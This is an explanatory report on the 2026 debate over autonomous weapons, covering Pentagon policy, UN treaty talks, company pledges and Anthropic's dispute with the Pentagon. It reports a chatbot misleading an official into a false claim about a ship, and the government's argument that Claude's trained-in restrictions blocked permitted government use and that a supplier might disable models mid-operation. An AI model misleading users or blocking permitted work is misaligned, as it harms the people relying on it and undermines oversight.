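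The first claim is hard to dispute, and both the Army survey that Arkin cited and the shooting down of the Iranian airliner support it. The phrase "even when legally compliant" strengthens the point, because a soldier can follow every rule, make an honest mistake and kill a family. If a machine would make fewer such mistakes, a treaty that required human control could lead to more deaths among the people it was meant to protect.

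The second claim is already true of some technology, such as missiles that steer themselves to a point a person has chosen. But the claim alone doesn't support the conclusion, because automation that helps a person aim, or warns of a child behind a partition, is compatible with a rule that a person must approve the shot. To argue against that rule, the administration needs evidence that a machine deciding alone does better than the same machine with a person checking it. It has offered no such evidence in public for cases where there is time to check, and for cases where there isn't, its argument is the same as Pathak's.

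The complaint about stigma has some merit. A badly drafted standard could cover ship-mounted guns that shoot down missiles, and hardly anybody wants to give up those guns. That is a reason to write the standard carefully, perhaps exempting weapons that fire at objects, as the Pentagon's own directive does.

Critics in Washington reject the idea that better accuracy would settle the matter. "Lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm," Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, said in a statement to NOTUS. On her view, even an algorithm with a perfect record would lack the conscience needed for a decision to kill. Gallego objects to the consequences. He argues that once AI takes people out of the kill chain, "it becomes easier to kill people", and so easier to go to war. Greater accuracy strengthens his argument, since robots that could fight accurately without American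 deaths would be the most tempting to use.

A more practical objection is that flexible rules work only if officials apply them and testers can reject a system. The 2023 directive incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which require staff to understand how a system works and be able to shut it off if it misbehaves. In October, a congressional watchdog reported on the department's AI weapons and other projects, some of which involve target recognition. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials said the projects don't always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

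The Pentagon's budget request for this year would also cut funding for its independent office of operational testing by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the directive, that office helps set the standards for testing autonomous weapons and judges whether the weapons it oversees have met them. The administration wants the world to rely on testing instead of a fixed rule on human control, so it should be enlarging that office.

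### AI in the strikes on Iran

The war in Iran gave both sides of the debate evidence to cite. According to Duncan, the US military has boasted that AI tools greatly increased the pace of its strikes. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign, according to NOTUS. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams were presumably working at once.

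Early in the war, the United States also struck an Iranian girls' school by mistake. The target list identified the school as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date. This doesn't show that an AI system caused the error, since people in earlier wars also bombed the wrong buildings because of old maps. But software that processes targets faster will also process wrong entries faster, unless the people checking them speed up too.

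In another case, according to a CNN investigation cited by the American magazine Reason, an official at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to help write a report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. The military nearly attacked the ship before it realised that the chatbot had misled the official. People corrected the mistake because they still had time to question the report.

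None of these was an autonomous weapon in the Pentagon's sense. Software that helps staff plan strikes or write reports isn't a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover it, however much it shapes the choice of target. The episodes are therefore poor evidence of how a Phantom would behave, but better evidence of what happens to human judgment when the work speeds up. Even if a person formally approved the strike on the school, that approval depended on the accuracy of the data.

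### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The administration is also building an organisation to spread these weapons. In April, Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing command. The budget request for the 2027 financial year included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. Other drone and counter-drone items brought the total to nearly $74 billion.

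By autumn the plan had grown into an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced at the Marine base in Quantico on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, a top-level headquarters that directs forces from several services (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

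The stated problem is slow buying. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that the command is meant to make up for an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. Its mission, in a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, is to build cheap uncrewed systems in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange", which means spending less on a weapon than the enemy loses to it. Hegseth named the team setting it up Project Agincourt, after the battle in 1415 in which English longbows beat a larger French army in armour. (France went on to win the war.)

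Under the memo's timetable, the Pentagon will send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command will begin limited operations by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass it.

This may not help Foundation. A robot as expensive as the Phantom is a poor fit for a strategy based on cheap mass production, and small flying drones will probably get most of the money. The larger effect may be on the rules, because Directive 3000.09 makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring their forces use autonomous weapons only as approved. The new commander would have that duty as well as the job of getting as many uncrewed weapons as possible into service.

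### The defence bill in Congress

Congress sets military policy each year in the National Defense Authorization Act. In the spring and early summer of 2026, after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, several Democrats tried to use it to limit autonomous weapons. Gillibrand introduced a separate bill on 2 June, and three other Democratic senators, Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, put forward their own proposals.

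The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. Duncan reports that the committee rejected the strictest of Gillibrand's limits, including a ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons. It did adopt a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate one.

Most of the committee's language came from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The draft both encourages and regulates autonomous weapons. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy and requires that commanders and operators be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". It also repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, which NOTUS criticised for leaving unclear what that judgment would look like.

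The draft is more specific than that criticism suggests. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop an attack, and have a fail-safe for switching to manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee would also write the directive's review process into law.

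The bill would come close to requiring that an armed Phantom be designed to keep a human on the loop. It would not require anyone to approve a shot, and a robot could meet a requirement to "allow for" supervision but still end up unsupervised in a basement with no signal. Investigators could at least use the records to find out afterwards why the robot fired.

Writing the review into law may matter more than any of the design rules. Hegseth can rewrite a directive by himself, but he could not drop a review that a statute required. Horowitz was untroubled by the rewrite but thought Congress could make a real difference by passing legislation that "enshrines the centrality of the human" in decisions about force.

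The committee's language will bind the Pentagon only if the House and Senate pass the same text and the president signs it. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it, before the September deadline for the new directive. The committee's draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. At the end of November, Hegseth's planners were still preparing to consult Congress about the powers they wanted for their own proposed command, and they had a fallback ready in case Congress never passed the legislation.

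## The case for an international ban

Any limit Congress sets will bind only American forces, so opponents of autonomous weapons want a treaty. The best-known opponents are UN Secretary-General António Guterres, Pope Leo XIV, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Most of them would leave many autonomous weapons legal, so it is only roughly right to say, as news reports tend to, that they all want to ban killer robots.

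### Four positions

Guterres discussed weapons at the opening of a UN conference on civilian AI in Geneva on 6 July 2026, because the same models and chips were now also being used on the battlefield. In the speech, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he described killer robots as machines that choose a target and take a life "without human control and judgment". He called this "morally repugnant" and said that international law must ban it.

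Guterres's definition could leave out a robot that works under some human control. Seven weeks later he issued a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. They renewed their 2023 call for "specific prohibitions and restrictions", and their moral red line was "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) pointed out that the appeal does not call for a blanket ban. So Guterres wants to outlaw machines that pick people to kill, but probably not every weapon that picks its own target.

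Pope Leo takes a stricter position in his first encyclical, a letter of authoritative Catholic teaching released on 25 May. The American bishops' conference (USCCB) quotes its main passage on weapons in *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026). Leo writes that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems", because moral judgment requires conscience, personal responsibility and "the recognition of the other as a person". Human Rights Watch's *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026) quotes another passage, in which Leo wants lethal force to stay under "effective, self-aware and responsible human control".

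Neither passage makes an exception for emergencies, so both rule out Pathak's robot even when there is less than a minute to act. Leo doesn't expect better technology to change this. Near the end of his encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), he writes that no computational system, however sophisticated, can create "a conscience that discerns good from evil". He leaves diplomats to draft the rules, and describes the UN as essential but in need of profound reform.

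The ICRC, which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, argues mainly from risk. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a short advocacy paper published in June, its central worry is that people who launch an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will hit, or when and where. In a longer document published in August, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which machines could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its concern includes wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also expects such weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

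These are largely predictions, so evidence could overturn some of them. If tests showed that a Phantom reliably recognised a surrendering soldier, the ICRC's legal argument would be weaker, but its worry about criminals and Leo's argument would be unaffected.

The ICRC also distrusts promises of precision. It observes that today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" and no better outcomes for civilians. That is a fair reason to be wary of sales claims, but people chose most of the targets in those wars, so those wars are weak evidence of how machines would choose.

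Stop Killer Robots agrees with most of this but fears that legal compliance could become the only test. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign warns that governments increasingly discuss whether the weapons can comply with the law, and may neglect meaningful human control as a result. The campaign would ban any robot that targeted people, even one that complied with the law well enough to pass such a test.

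### The two-part proposal and the armed Phantom

The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. The ICRC sets it out like this:

1. **Prohibit** autonomous weapons that are unpredictable, and those that target humans directly.
2. **Restrict** all the others, by limiting what they may attack and the area, duration, situations and scale of their use.

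For the ban on targeting people, the ICRC has proposed exact wording. It would cover any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents a person. (A target profile is the pattern that the software looks for.)

The other weapons could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be full of ordinary passengers by the time a weapon finds it. A tank is much less likely to stop being a lawful target.

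Applied to different versions of the Phantom, the proposal gives these results:

| What the robot does | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Asks an operator before each shot | Outside the treaty, because it isn't an autonomous weapon |
| Chooses and shoots people while a supervisor watches | Prohibited |
| Chooses and shoots people with nobody able to stop it | Prohibited |
| Shoots down drones by itself | Allowed, within limits |
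| Fires a rocket at a tank by itself | Allowed, within limits, even though the crew may die |

The second row depends on how the treaty defines an autonomous weapon. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN's expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), contains the definition that diplomats had provisionally agreed by last December. It covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". On the natural reading, a supervisor who watches and does nothing has not intervened. Under the draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person merely sets the parameters of the target, so the robot that an operator sends after four gunmen would count too.

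The ICRC would therefore forbid an autonomous Phantom that searches buildings and shoots gunmen, however accurate it is. The Pentagon would instead require a senior review of it.

### The dignity argument

Accuracy would be beside the point if it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill someone. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, gave an early scholarly version of this view in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that the rights to life and due process create a duty not to hand a machine the power to start using lethal force, unless a human has judged that it is legitimate "in each individual case". Philosophers usually call this family of arguments the dignity argument. It goes roughly as follows:

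1. Whoever decides to kill a person must be able to grasp what that person's life is worth, and to treat it as a reason not to kill.
2. A machine can't grasp this.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a person and fires, the machine has made the decision to kill that person.
4. So it is wrong to let autonomous weapons select people and fire at them.

The first premise is moral. The second is fairly safe for today's machines, but Leo's claim that it will hold for every future machine is much bolder. The third is easy to overlook, and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, would probably dispute it. In his account, a commander has already decided to use force by the time the weapon picks a target. If that earlier decision counts as the decision to kill, then someone who understands the value of life made it. Asaro's insistence on each individual case rules out this objection, because the commander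 who sent the robot into the building didn't know there was anyone in the back room.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser supported the first premise in 2015 with an imaginary soldier. He is a sociopath who sees nothing wrong with harming people, but he fights in a just war and happens to kill only lawful targets. They argued that sending him is still wrong in some way, because he kills without responding to the moral reasons that justify the killing. An autonomous weapon has the same defect. Most people would want a commander to send an equally effective soldier with a conscience instead. But the example only shows that the right reasons matter when everything else is equal. If the sociopath shot half as many bystanders as the other soldier, I suspect most people living where the fighting took place would prefer him.

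Some critics of the dignity argument reply that shells and landmines don't understand the value of life either, and armies have long used them. This objection is weak for shells, since a gunner chooses where to aim, but stronger for mines, which kill whoever steps on them. Defenders of the argument can accept the comparison and oppose mines too. Most countries have already banned anti-personnel mines, and the ICRC's wording about "presence, proximity or contact" closely follows the definition in the 1997 mine-ban treaty. But governments banned them largely because mines keep killing farmers and children for years after a war, so the treaty is a stronger precedent for banning weapons that harm civilians than for banning weapons that lack a conscience.

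Critics also point out that people often kill with no more thought than a machine. A frightened nineteen-year-old who shoots someone holding a phone hasn't weighed the value of a life, and neither has a gunner who shells a map square. The usual answer is that a human could have thought about it. Soldiers can hesitate or refuse an order, and occasionally do, which is a real safeguard. But it is odd to say that a killing respects the victim's dignity because the killer could have thought about it and didn't.

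The hardest reply to answer is that the victims might prefer the more accurate killer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that soldiers searching 100 buildings would kill ten bystanders by mistake, and that autonomous robots would kill five. Anyone who still prefers the soldiers must explain why dignity is worth five extra deaths. Leo would refuse to weigh the deaths this way because he denies that moral judgment reduces to calculation. His position is consistent, but the bystanders who would die as a result had no say in it.

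The choice is that stark only when no operator has time to approve the shot, because approval would satisfy the dignity argument and keep most of the accuracy. A hostage about to be shot has dignity too, and I doubt that respect for the gunman requires letting the hostage die. The dignity argument is weakest in the emergency Duncan describes, provided that the robot can pick out the gunman, and is much stronger in ordinary building searches.

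The dignity argument also doesn't match the proposed treaty. A missile that chooses a tank by itself kills the crew with no more understanding of their lives than a Phantom would have, yet the two-part proposal would prohibit the Phantom but only regulate the missile. The ICRC has a good practical reason for this distinction, since software can recognise a tank more easily than it can tell a fighter from a civilian, but dignity does not justify it. Anyone who relies on dignity alone should either want a broader ban than the ICRC does or explain why being inside a tank makes a difference.

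Supporters and critics disagree about whether the emotional burden of killing is worth keeping. Semafor's *UN secretary general seeks ban on AI weapons* answered Guterres by citing a philosopher's 2022 remark that robots would spare young men and women "the moral burden" of wars. According to Human Rights Watch, Pope Leo and his predecessor, Francis, argued that handing lethal decisions to algorithms insulates politicians and military leaders from the moral weight of their actions. These claims are compatible. Sparing a young marine from nightmares is good, but it is much more worrying if the president who started the war also feels less of the burden.

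### The worry about human shape

The arguments so far apply to autonomous weapons of any shape. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, shares the usual objections, including that such weapons blur accountability and make war easier to start. But she told the BBC, in a report reprinted by Hiru News, that she finds the human form "extra worrying". She argues that as people get used to humanoids in civilian life, the machines may come to seem familiar and trustworthy, and people may misread danger.

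The same model of Phantom could carry parts in one city and a rifle in another. During a building search, someone who has met humanoids only in warehouses may walk up to an armed one to ask for help, when the safe response is to stand still with empty hands. A wounded fighter might expect a robot with a human shape to understand a gesture that any soldier would.

Van Rooijen offered no evidence that people would make this mistake, and she could be wrong. A faceless black robot holding a rifle doesn't look friendly, and civilians in a war zone would probably learn quickly to fear it. The danger seems greater when the robot's weapon is out of sight, or when armies use similar models to deliver food and carry casualties, though clear markings might help.

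Her objection also applies to a humanoid that a person controls remotely, because a civilian in the corridor can't see who is deciding. Neither the expert group's December draft nor the ICRC's proposed additions mention a weapon's shape.

### The treaty talks before 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member countries. Its separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons. Supporters of a ban cite the protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed them before their use became widespread. The precedent is encouraging, but blinding lasers were probably easier to give up, because armies had many other ways to stop a soldier and had not organised their plans around lasers.

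The talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the member countries set up the expert group in 2016. In 2023 they told it to draft elements of an "instrument" without prejudging its nature, which left open whether the result would be binding. The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Stop Killer Robots (2025) reports that in November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The second resolution asked the CCW countries to finish the draft "with a view to future negotiation".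 Such resolutions don't bind governments, and a country can vote for one without wanting a strict treaty.

### The 2026 draft and who opposed it

The expert group entered its final year with the December draft. Some of the draft's prohibitions repeat existing law, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Another covers weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit, as the law of war already requires. This roughly matches the "unpredictable" half of the ICRC's first category, but the draft omits the half about targeting people.

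For everything else, the GGE on LAWS called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is a compromise between the campaigners' "meaningful human control" and the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it keeps "appropriate", the Pentagon's most flexible word. The practical measures are more demanding. States should limit how long and where a weapon operates, which types of target it may attack and how many times it may attack by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time and ensure that it can't significantly change its mission without a human. These rules would prevent a robot from deciding to follow a gunman into the next building.

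One line in an earlier draft said only that states "should" restrict the weapons to "military objects", but read literally, that restriction would rule out a robot that shoots at people. The July draft no longer included it, according to the ICRC, which asked governments to restore a stronger version and add its proposed ban on targeting people. The ICRC still judged the July draft good enough to start negotiations.

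The group adopted its final report by consensus on Friday 4 September. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called the outcome "a monumental result" when he presented it the following week, at a preparatory meeting for the CCW's Review Conference. The UN has published an automatic transcript of that session, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, in which several governments describe their positions:

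- **Austria** found the result well below its expectations. A few delegations, which it didn't name, had made changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, and the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria wanted negotiations to start anyway, and thought that more discussion would settle nothing.
- **Russia** welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. It argued that existing law is enough, that the weapons have humanitarian advantages, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
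- **The United Kingdom** wanted to build on the report within the CCW and keep the consensus.
- **China** supported developing rules, also by consensus, and hoped for a "mutually acceptable" next step.

Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The American statement that Duncan found in the archived video fits her account, since it warned against stigmatising innovation. The United States and Russia had fairly similar positions on human control, since both wanted to leave a lot to each government's discretion.

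### What the Review Conference decided

The Review Conference met in Geneva in the third week of November. Guterres asked the delegates by video for a legally binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations.

The UN conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). No country committed to binding rules. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass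 was either half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty, and he leaves office at the end of the year without one. In den Bosch had said in March that governments would realistically miss the deadline, according to ThePrint.

This year's UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons won the support of 163 states, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). Of the world's countries, 130 have gone further and backed a legally binding treaty.

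That majority can get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots explains that under Article 8 of the convention, any member can propose a new protocol in writing, and if at least 65 members agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to every country. By August, 66 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That is one more than the number needed, but some of them may not want to join talks that Russia and the United States might ignore.

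A treaty made this way would bind only the countries that joined it. It could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but it would not stop Russia from building them. Pathak's complaint that "no one else shares that" would still apply to the rivals he worries about most. Countries that join can also leave, as several European governments recently did with the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia. A ban on robot soldiers would come under the same pressure if only one side in a war had promised not to use them.

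## Robot makers and AI companies that refuse or set conditions

Companies can refuse to supply a weapon without waiting for a treaty. Some robot makers have promised not to arm their machines, while some AI companies work with the military but won't supply software for some kinds of weapons. Their reasons are often more modest than Pope Leo's. Ryan Gariepy and Dario Amodei both argue that today's technology isn't good enough, so in principle they could accept a better machine.

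### Gariepy's question about email

Gariepy took his firm, Clearpath Robotics, into the international campaign against autonomous weapons in 2014. Duncan says it was the first company in the industry to join. To show people what is at stake, Gariepy asks whether they would let a robot manage all their email. "The technology is not ready yet," he said. "They fail in unexpected ways."

Anyone who wouldn't trust software with email should hesitate before trusting it with a rifle, because the sender of a bad email can usually apologise.

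He asks about *all* their email, which matters because most people already let a spam filter decide by itself which messages to hide. The filter's job is narrow, and they can check the folder later. Iron Dome is more like the spam filter, while a robot searching a building is more like an assistant that reads and answers everything, because it may meet a child, a fighter trying to surrender, or something no tester thought of. The question is therefore a decent argument for treating an armed Phantom differently from a rocket interceptor, but a poor one for a permanent ban, because people may well let an assistant handle all their email eventually.

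### The 2022 pledge

On 6 October 2022, six companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022) lists them as Boston Dynamics (which makes the robot dog Spot), Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics.

The promise covers both remotely controlled and autonomous robots. The signatories warned in their open letter, quoted by Fortune (2022), that arming either kind would create new dangers and "serious ethical issues". A signatory therefore couldn't sell a Phantom with a rifle even if an operator did all the aiming, although the ICRC's proposed treaty would allow such a sale.

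The companies worried mainly about misuse and public trust, rather than about machines making decisions. Robert Playter, who then ran Boston Dynamics, pointed to individuals who had tried to attach weapons to robots they had bought. In their letter, reproduced in ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized*, the companies look forward to robots as "companions in our homes". A company with that ambition also has a commercial reason to avoid news coverage of its robots carrying guns.

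The pledge's signatories don't object to "existing technologies" that governments use to defend themselves, as ZME Science pointed out, so they don't oppose armed drones. They said they would try to stop customers from adding weapons but didn't say exactly how. They also asked governments to prohibit misuse and other robot makers to join them, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Robotics companies call on policymakers not to weaponize robots*. Boston Dynamics still supports dangerous public-safety work such as inspecting unexploded bombs.

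It is hard to tell whether all six have kept the promise since, because they appointed nobody to check. Unitree, a Chinese company, is the most doubtful case. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a robot dog that had a rifle on its back, and some observers thought it looked like a Unitree model. Unitree has said that it doesn't sell to the military. That could be true even if Unitree made the robot, since an army can buy one through a middleman and add the rifle itself.

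Companies that didn't sign can also supply what the signatories won't. Arms manufacturers had already fitted guns to robot dogs made by Ghost Robotics. Its chief executive at the time, Jiren Parikh, said the company would not "dictate to our government customers how they use the robots", though it sold only to the United States and its allies.

Figure, an American company that makes humanoids, apparently avoids all military work. Pathak told Asplund in an interview that Figure "has sworn off doing anything in defense", as quoted in Sacra's *Foundation's Dual-Use Humanoid Strategy*. He was describing a competitor, so this is weak evidence of Figure's exact policy. Taken literally, his statement means that Figure would not sell the army even a robot that carried boxes or wounded soldiers.

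Unlike Figure, Foundation sought military work. Sacra noted that the logistics work Foundation first planned for the military closely resembled factory work and would bring in revenue and training data. Figure's rule against military work is crude, since it excludes harmless and even life-saving jobs, but it is easy to follow because nobody at the company has to judge which military jobs are too close to weapons.

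### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was already in wide military use when the company fell out with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the rules for military users had always barred "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". With both limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

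That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a review, so the clause would have let the Pentagon use Claude in such a weapon.

Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to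 comply.

Amodei refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he objected to mass surveillance on principle, but to autonomous weapons mostly on practical grounds. He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to the defence of democracy, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". But he said current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and the guardrails they would need didn't exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

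Amodei's position is narrower than both a ban and the 2022 pledge. He declined to supply one product for one use, and he offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His statement contains no error rates, so outsiders must take his claim about reliability largely on trust. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's faults to a customer this large.

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on two laws.

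### The government's reasons

The administration mainly argues that military decisions belong to the government. When an appeals court declined in April to suspend one of the designations, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). On this view, Congress and the president should decide what the military may do because they answer to voters and Amodei doesn't.

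The administration also argued that Anthropic's limits made Claude a practical danger. In a four-page memo on 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael called Claude a "black box" that Anthropic might disable or alter during an operation, and wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. Michael later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would need to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. If that is accurate, it is a serious problem, because a commander under fire can't wait for a software company to respond.

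Michael also cited a real case, in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Media reports identified the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, Michael wrote that the question "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

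The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, made the most general version of the argument in a brief to the appeals court. It argued that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk, even if it doesn't intend sabotage. The same is true of robots, because soldiers following a Phantom through a door need to know in advance which commands it will not carry out.

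Anthropic disputed much of this. It had no objection to the January operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon so before the designation. Anthropic also gave the California court evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it can't see what the Pentagon types into Claude and can't change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The ban on autonomous warfare was a contract term that Anthropic could not enforce by shutting the model off.

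The government's principle is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, but it doesn't support the administration's view that a company that makes boots for the army, for example, shouldn't use Claude to do its accounts.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because each law sends challenges to a different one. The cases had opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. Her main evidence was the government's behaviour. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. On 4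 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. A week after the ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The second designation was still in force.

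The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision by two votes to one on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for it. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from doing things they wanted. Judge Lin had examined one such incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that no bad motive is needed. Bot Mutiny quotes the judges as writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that Anthropic may have no remote switch, but observed that the Pentagon will need new versions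 of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each one.

The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals judges had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Judge Lin concluded that the government's motive was retaliation against a critic, while the majority in Washington held that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that officials considered essential.

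Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that Congress was targeting deceptive sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", and that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, shares that worry in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Under the majority's reasoning, Foundation might also become a supply chain risk if it put its November condition, that a person keeps the final decision on force, into a contract and into the robot's software.

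Neither court decided whether Claude could safely choose targets, but at the May hearing Katsas described the model as "still unpredictable" and his colleague Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They meant this as support for the Pentagon, but Amodei gives a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

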